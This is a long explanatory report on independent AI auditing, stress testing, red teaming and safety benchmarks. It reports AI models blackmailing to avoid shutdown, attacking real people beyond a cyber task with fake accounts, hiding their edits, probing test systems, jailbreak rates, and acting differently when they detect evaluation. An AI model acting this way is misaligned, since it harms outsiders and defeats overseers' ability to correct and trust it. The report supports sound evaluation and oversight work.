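Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to a model's internals as well as queries, because it allows stronger attacks and better explanations of the model's behaviour. Another reason emerged in August 2026, when the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently to the same task depending on who they appear to be talking to. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the average effects were small, but that the models were more cautious with people presented as employees of AI laboratories. Older models sometimes mentioned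 in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may not notice the change. An auditor could therefore collect slightly safer answers than users such as patients get.

METR's investigators had unusually deep access and could read the research model's reasoning, but they could not question the model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments, such as changing the instructions to see whether the model would behave differently.

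More material does not necessarily help an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can point them to the documents that matter. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had compiled the records. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that several companies have promised to give evaluators access.

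Developers object to deep access for two main reasons. The first is the risk of theft, since every extra person or computer with access to a model's weights gives a thief another target. The second is commercial confidentiality, since an auditor who examines two rivals will know the secrets of both. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that companies often don't know what information an assessor needs, so they fear handing over too much and weakening their own security.

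These are good reasons to stop an auditor from copying or publishing information, but much weaker reasons to stop the auditor from looking at it. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors analyse the weights through a secure interface that prevents copying. Auditors can also work at the company's offices, as METR's team did, and sign contracts that penalise leaks. An auditor can have its own security audited, as METR has. The UK Government planned to have a group of industry and professional bodies map what information each type of assessment requires, which could at least settle some arguments about whether a request is reasonable.

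Giving auditors the deepest access can undermine their independence. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in frontier AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing down. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams. Chiodo warned that evaluators with a badge and a desk make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

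Short postings would reduce this risk, but newcomers would spend much of their time learning how the company works. METR's team had planned a two-day visit, and found on each of its two later visits that it had misunderstood parts of the incident or lacked important records. A company could instead keep one team on site for a year or two and have a separate team, with no social ties to the staff, review the first team's conclusions.

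### Competence and the shortage of auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. For the medical assistant, the team would need at least a doctor, a statistician, a machine-learning engineer and a security specialist, as well as someone trained in judging records and controls. Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

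Buyers cannot easily tell which assessors are competent. The UK Government found that certificates of skill in AI assurance were already available, but their quality was difficult to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Assessors' tools also vary in quality. The government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

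Britain's AI assurance market contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed an estimated 12,500 people. The roadmap's foreword puts the number of companies at more than 524, but its introduction estimates 161 UK-based assurance firms. The gap probably reflects different definitions of an assurance firm, so neither number should be given much weight. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the market. The government thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to wider use of AI were removed.

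It identified four barriers to good third-party assurance:

- **Quality.** Technical standards are unfinished, so it is unclear what assessors should hold a system to, or what anyone should hold the assessors to.
- **Skills.** Firms struggle to find people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards.
- **Information.** Companies are reluctant to share what an assessor needs.
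- **Innovation.** New AI capabilities require new tests, but assessors and developers have few places to work on them together.

The government promised £11 million for new assurance methods, along with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to a recognised profession. It decided not to start by accrediting firms or certifying their methods because it considered the market too immature. It warned that certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not. Its preferred route has the same problem, since nobody can certify an individual's skills before deciding which skills the job requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also found the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc.

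Demand for AI audits is growing. Johnson (2026) writes in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory. A bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026 would have the state certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. The European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June, as Stan reported, and six companies need outside assessors to meet their commitments under the White House accord. But many people with the right technical skills can earn more by building models than by auditing them.

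Even skilled auditors can run out of time. METR's team had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the records had averaged just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 30 years to finish.

The team therefore delegated most of the reading to Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Wijk and colleagues think that human researchers with enough time would have done better, but that nobody could have investigated the incident so quickly without AI.

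AI can therefore ease the shortage of auditors, but only if people check enough of its work. The investigators validated some of their methods against known answers. For example, they compared the times they had reconstructed for agents' actions with 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Auditors could also plant errors in the material, as the hospital did when it tested its pharmacists, and count how many the AI finds.

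This kind of work is also expensive. At the usual price, the credits for METR's six days would have cost around $67,000 a day, not including salaries. Few non-profits could pay that for every serious incident, so they will depend on developers' generosity unless someone else funds them. Desai also warns that if assessments cost too much, small developers will go without them.

### Who counts as qualified, and to check what

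The White House accord doesn't specify who can act as an outside auditor. Desai would set minimum qualifications and require assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work. Assessors would also have to use defined criteria, explain their methods, state in their reports what they left out, and submit to independent quality review. Desai sells assessments and would benefit from most of these rules. Strict entry requirements could also shut out small research groups that are good at finding flaws. The disclosure rules are easier to defend because they cost little and would also apply to Desai's firm.

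Even a competent auditor's finding doesn't help if the auditor checks the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several assessment systems that policymakers are considering, including audits of particular uses, approved private verifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release and evaluators based inside companies. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most or protect AI companies more than the public.

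A 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, for example, appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor could follow such a law perfectly and still leave most applicants no better protected. People who could be harmed should therefore have a say in an audit's scope, along with the company and the auditor.

### Freedom to publish

Under METR's agreement, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the models' written reasoning more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

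The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This helps readers judge how much they are missing, though they still have to take the investigators' word for what counts as important.

A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Few auditors are so candid, and they stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The pressure may vary between organisations. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*,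 a member of Redwood wrote that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its survival.

When investigations are voluntary, investigators can reasonably argue for some restraint in their reports, because humiliating the first company to allow an investigation may mean that no company allows another. This argument would be weaker if the law required access after serious incidents, since investigators would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

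Amodei's proposal would give Anthropic's evaluators the right to publish. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

Chiodo's position seems too strict, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would make everyone less safe. But under the proposed rule, a company could cite security to withhold a finding when its real concern was that the finding was unfavourable. For example, if an evaluator found that a simple trick gets past the medical assistant's filter, the finding would be both security-sensitive and unfavourable to the company.

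Researchers who discover a software flaw often tell the company privately, give it a set period to fix it and then publish. An AI auditor could do the same, and could report immediately that a serious flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. If some information must stay secret permanently, a neutral third party could rule on each redaction, or the auditor could give the full report to a regulator.

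A company might sue evaluators who test its models without an invitation, or close their accounts. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists copyright and contract claims against researchers among the main risks of outside evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points out that outside evaluators lack the legal protections that software security researchers have built up. A company that wanted credible outside findings could promise not to take action against people who test its models in good faith, including those whose results it dislikes.

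## Stress testing under realistic and hostile conditions

An honest and capable auditor can still miss a fault that appears only when things go wrong. The hospital's 5,000 everyday questions, for example, reveal little about how the medical assistant would perform in an epidemic or under deliberate misuse. A stress test looks for such faults by making conditions deliberately harsher than normal use. It has five parts, shown here with invented details:

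- **Scenario:** what goes wrong. A flu epidemic hits the city, and the assistant loses its connection to the hospital's drug database.
- **Severity:** how bad it gets. Questions arrive at ten times the usual rate, and half of them leave out the patient's age or other medicines.
- **Pass mark:** the worst acceptable result. Of 1,000 answers, no more than two may recommend a harmful dose.
- **Tester:** who designs and runs it. An outside laboratory does both, and the company learns the scenario only afterwards.
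- **Consequence:** what follows a failure. The hospital must switch the assistant off whenever the database is down.

Unlike the ordinary test, a stress test cannot estimate how often patients will get a harmful answer. If the assistant gave harmful answers to 30 of the 1,000 epidemic questions, that would not mean 3% of its everyday answers are harmful, because the laboratory chose conditions that may occur once in ten years. A benchmark keeps its tasks and scoring fixed so that people can compare systems, but a stress tester may change tactics mid-test once an attack starts to work, so two systems may face quite different tests.

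### Two bank stress tests

The best-known stress tests calculate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe downturn. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

The United States ran such a test in 2009, when investors did not know which large banks would survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* covered all 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets. The European Banking Authority (EBA) tested 90 banks in 2011, while several European governments were struggling to repay their debts.

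| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A recession deeper than forecasters expected | A recession, but no government default |
| Severity | Losses of up to $599 billion over two years | Two bad years, set by the European Central Bank |
| Pass mark | Common equity of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets | Core capital of at least 5% of risk-weighted assets |
| Tester | The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies | The banks themselves, with checks by national supervisors and the EBA |
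| Consequence of failing | Raise the missing capital within six months, from the government if investors refused | Present a plan for raising it within three months |

Ten of the American banks fell short, by a total of $75 billion, according to newspaper headlines collected by beSpacific. The OCC (2009), which regulates national banks, stressed that the exercise was neither a solvency test nor a prediction. A bank with a shortfall could pay its debts but lacked enough capital to absorb losses in a bad case. The Federal Reserve (2009) announced that the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November, and it thought that publishing the test results had increased public confidence.

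The Federal Reserve was judging its own test, and the scenario was not very severe. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but the actual figure was 9.3%. *U.S. 2009 Stress Test* (Ross, Rhee and Metrick, 2015) explains that the Treasury needed to convince the public that banks could withstand a very adverse economy. The government's promise to supply any missing capital may have convinced people as much as the calculations did.

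In Europe, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed its stress test easily, with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, about twice the pass mark. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that it came close to collapse less than 12 weeks later. Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it a few days before 15 October, the date by which the EBA (2011) had recommended that banks below the pass mark present their plans.

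The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt. The European Commission defended it by saying that debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, because a stress test should cover a deterioration that investors already fear. The test also measured the wrong thing for Dexia, which financed long-term assets with short-term loans. Once lenders stopped renewing them, Dexia could run out of cash even with plenty of capital on paper.

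The Commission also pointed out that the test had disclosed banks' exposure to government debt. But both exercises published results for each bank, so disclosure cannot explain why only one reassured investors. The American scenario covered the losses that investors feared most, and money was available to fill any shortfall the test revealed.

A failed bank stress test shows how much capital the bank must raise, because its losses and capital are both measured in money. AI has no agreed pass mark equivalent to a capital ratio. If the assistant recommends 30 harmful doses in 1,000 answers, that result doesn't show what the company must add or how much of it, and the company can't offset those doses against the assistant's good record on cybersecurity. Bank supervisors can also model a recession on paper, whereas AI testers usually have to run the real system, which can cause harm and may behave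 differently because it is being tested.

### Attackers, users and emergencies

In red teaming, people or programs act as an attacker or a careless user. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Across 44 realistic settings, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment.

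More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Even at that rate, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. The competition showed that the agents had weaknesses, but it had no pass mark, so it did not establish whether any of them was safe enough to use.

Safeguard tests measure how much work it takes to defeat a particular protection, such as a filter that blocks advice on overdoses. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) states that the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The institute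 says the underlying report drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

Hours of expert work are probably the closest thing AI testing has to a common unit of severity, but the number of hours depends on the experts' tools. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took experts several hours to break in 2025 might take less time for an attacker with a similar tool.

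Trials with real users can reveal failures that involve no attacker. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of ten medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Many left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's answer. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. The participants were also not really ill. Even so, a hospital that had tested only the assistant's answers to complete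 questions would have badly overestimated how much it helped patients.

Such trials need access to a product and its users. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot gave testers this access in 2025 by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing, red teaming and field tests in which people use the application as they normally would.

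A simulated emergency can test how an AI system behaves in an invented crisis, or how a company's managers respond to one. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result therefore shows that the behaviour was possible, but not how common it would be.

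### When a test reaches real people

AISI designed a cybersecurity test in July 2026 to resemble a real attack. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models.

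In ten of those runs, agents went beyond their task and took actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its Claude Mythos 5 model. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

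The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The people the agents targeted had also never agreed to take part in a test.

The unsanctioned actions took place from 25 to 28 July. AISI discovered the incident only after a general security alert picked up unusual traffic, and contained it within about an hour of discovery. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. A mistake in some of the instructions made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, but this cannot fully explain the incident, since some agents overstepped even when they had all the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

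There had been warnings. AISI had already described a model that, when given an accidentally unsolvable task, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Anthropic's four earlier incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the four when it first searched about 141,000 records. It later widened the search to 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

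In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported AISI's attempt to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

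Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet once about four had been added, it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person, so an assessor who only questioned the model could have passed it. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The team then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did.

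These simulations put no outsiders at risk, so AISI may not have needed the live internet at all. But the institute knew what to simulate largely because of what had happened in July. Simulations are also less realistic. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI was resuming most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each test and changes to test design. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of having it by default. A hospital could similarly have pharmacists check the assistant's answers during a trial before patients see them. This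 would prevent most of the harm but make the trial less realistic, because patients would never act on unreviewed advice.

### When a system recognises the test

A test can be badly misleading when the product can detect it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

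Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. An AI model might come to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, and many models now appear to recognise when they may be being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that several properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

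A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a different measurement, from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's records, researchers reading the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the results.

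The blackmail experiment suggests how large the effect could be. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real life and so look more dangerous than it is, while one that suspects its behaviour is being tested may hold back and look safer. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models considered this possibility much more often and attacked much less. Mythos 5.1, for example, attempted to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5.

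This could be a great improvement in safety, a greater ability to spot tests, or some of each. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which. Järviniemi and colleagues do not think their evidence can settle the matter.

Regulators responded to the Volkswagen emissions scandal by testing more cars on the road, and the European Union made such tests compulsory for new models from 2017. Testers of the medical assistant could similarly slip test questions in among those of real patients, and check a sample of real conversations afterwards. Realistic testing is much harder with an agent that might attack someone, because the most realistic test is also the most dangerous.

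It is also difficult to keep an agent from realising that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name and one operator's identity from inside an isolated test environment, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures. The tighter controls that AISI introduced after July protect the public, but they may also give models more clues that they are being tested.

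### How much a pass is worth

Many testers regard failures as informative because one successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable. They regard passes as nearly worthless because even a hundred unsuccessful attacks may only mean that the testers were unskilled, in a hurry or looking in the wrong place. Dexia's pass supports this view. AISI gave similar warnings about one of its own alignment tests, noting that the models might have recognised the evaluation and that the test covered only a limited number of scenarios.

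Failures also need careful interpretation. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its July runs, but its cyber filters were off and some tasks seemed impossible, so that percentage does not apply to the products the public uses. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even when a model has reasoned that its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 used the same reasoning in July to justify attacking a real person.

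Passing a stress test can be useful evidence of safety, but its value depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If the testers would catch such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 17%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. If the system can recognise the test and behave well throughout, the result may barely change the assessor's estimate.

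Testers can make a pass more convincing by reporting how many hours they spent, what skills and access they had, which safeguards were on, and how often the system showed signs of detecting the test. They should also report how much computing power they gave it. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, so a model that seems unable to do something dangerous with little computing power may be able to do it with more.

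The 80% in the example is harder to establish. Testers can estimate it by planting flaws in a copy of the system, as the hospital planted errors to test its pharmacists. In 2025, AISI used a game of this kind to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

Good documentation does not make up for a badly chosen scenario. The EBA published detailed figures for Dexia, but they did not help anyone who took the bank's pass as a sign that it could survive a government debt crisis. The hospital's epidemic test has the same limitation. A pass would be decent evidence that the assistant can cope with a flood of incomplete questions while its drug database is down, but almost no evidence of how it would respond to a patient who spends an evening trying to talk it into revealing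 a lethal dose.

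## Standardised benchmarks and how their results can be verified

A hospital choosing between three AI medical assistants can use a benchmark to give all three the same test, but companies can prepare their systems for a fixed test. Anyone relying on a score therefore has to ask whether the benchmark measures safety at all, and then whether preparation inflated the score.

AILuminate is the most complete attempt at an industry-wide safety benchmark. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project to measure how fast computers run AI, developed it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which tests how general-purpose chatbots respond to people who ask for harmful content.

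### How AILuminate works

The benchmark starts from a written standard with 12 categories of hazard:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections. These matter for some products and not for others.

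The standard describes acceptable and unacceptable answers for each category. For example, a chatbot may explain what money laundering is but may not help someone do it.

MLCommons hired three main suppliers to write 24,000 prompts in English. It randomly drew a practice set for developers and an official set that it keeps secret, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a user who simply asks for something harmful, and others imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each conversation ends after one answer. MLCommons says a French version is available and Chinese and Hindi versions are in development. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the whole family of benchmarks, including newer ones for attacks and images, has 59,624 prompts and covers 109 models.

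A panel of language models marks most of the 12,000 answers from each system, because having people mark them all would be slow and expensive. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three human raters had marked, using the majority's mark. It keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their marks, because a developer with a copy of the panel could build it into a product as a filter to block the answers that would lose marks.

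The score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. Except at the very top, the grade depends on the ratio between this score and that of a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring models among small open ones (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download) and uses the worse of their two scores. If the two models violated the standard in 2% and 3% of answers, the reference would be 3%, and the grades would work like this:

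| Grade | Rule | Violating answers, if the reference is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference | Up to 1.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference | 4.5% to 9% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 9% or more |

The first English results from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covered 15 systems. None was rated Excellent, four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral's largest model was rated Fair on its own and Good with an added filter, so a buyer needs to know which configuration was graded.

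### What the grades hide

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* is a draft test of how well 39 unnamed systems resist attacks. A grade of Good means that a system does about as well as the best small models anyone can download, which may not be very safe. The grade covers rates of violating answers from 7.7% to 23.1%. Even on this scale, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use.

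In a draft Chinese version of the benchmark, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system could earn Good on indiscriminate weapons with violations in up to 89.5% of its answers. No system could be Poor in that category, because the threshold for Poor is three times the reference rate, which would be more than 100%. These are practice results from an unfinished benchmark, but they show that a relative grade can mean little when the reference is weak.

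The reference also changes over time. If it fell from 3% to 1%, a system with 2% violating answers would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. MLCommons intends this, so that expectations rise as technology improves, but it makes a grade without a date hard to interpret.

The judge also makes mistakes. MLCommons tuned it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it flags many harmless ones. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers (an invented figure). A perfectly safe assistant would score 2% and could never earn Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the judge wrongly flags the reference system's answers too, which substantially reduces the effect of false alarms on grades. Some effect would remain, however. If the judge also missed 10% of real violations, a system with a true violation rate of 1% would score 2.9%, and a reference with a true rate of 3% would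 score 4.6%. The system would be graded Good, although it deserves Very Good because its true rate is a third of the reference's. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a result can span more than one grade.

MLCommons now wants buyers to rely on these results. In February 2026 it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons argues that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set out how to manage AI but not what measurements would show that a model's risk is acceptable. The programme has three planned parts:

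- a testing service, with practice runs during development and an official test for verified results;
- a risk label that condenses the results for buyers and other non-specialists;
- a framework for adapting the benchmarks to other languages, regions and industries.

The label is likely to matter most, because many people who see it will never read the report it is based on. Google and Microsoft also make systems that such a label might grade, so buyers should ask who sets the boundaries between grades.

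### Whether the score measures safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, in AILuminate's category for specialised advice, raters check whether an answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but they are instructed not to judge accuracy. If the medical assistant recommended ten times the safe dose and added "please consult your doctor", the answer could pass, while the correct dose without a disclaimer would fail. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards they do not test, but a hospital that saw only a good grade for "specialised advice" could easily assume that the assistant's advice was accurate.

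Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford trial in which people sought medical advice from AI models, also led a review of this problem. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. They found that:

- 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness";
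- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- at least 27% chose some of their questions because they were easy to get;
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to;
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Convenient questions can make benchmark scores misleading in ways that are hard to notice. Some benchmarks reuse an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones. Medical exam questions probably have a similar flaw, because they tend to include the facts that real patients forget to mention.

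The review has limits. A second expert reassessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first. The review also covered only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out AILuminate and many companies' benchmarks. AILuminate does fairly well by the review's standards because it defines its hazards in detail and publishes its weaknesses, though all its prompts are artificial.

One way to check validity is to compare tests. Two tests of the same property should give similar results, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different properties should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. Stanford researchers run two safety benchmarks, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, whose November 2025 scores appear in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark*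 (2025). Six models took both:

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The benchmarks rank the models in almost exactly the same order, which suggests that they measure something in common, but their scores for the weaker models differ widely. With a pass mark of 0.8, all six models would pass HELM Safety but only two would pass AIR-Bench. Part of the gap arises because HELM Safety averages five tests, so high scores on some can offset a low score on another. Grok-4 scored at least 0.92 on four of the tests but 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

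### Safety scores that track general capability

Scores on different safety tests may all partly reflect general ability. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most (the first principal component), which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and −100% the reverse.

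| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when it doesn't | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
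| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

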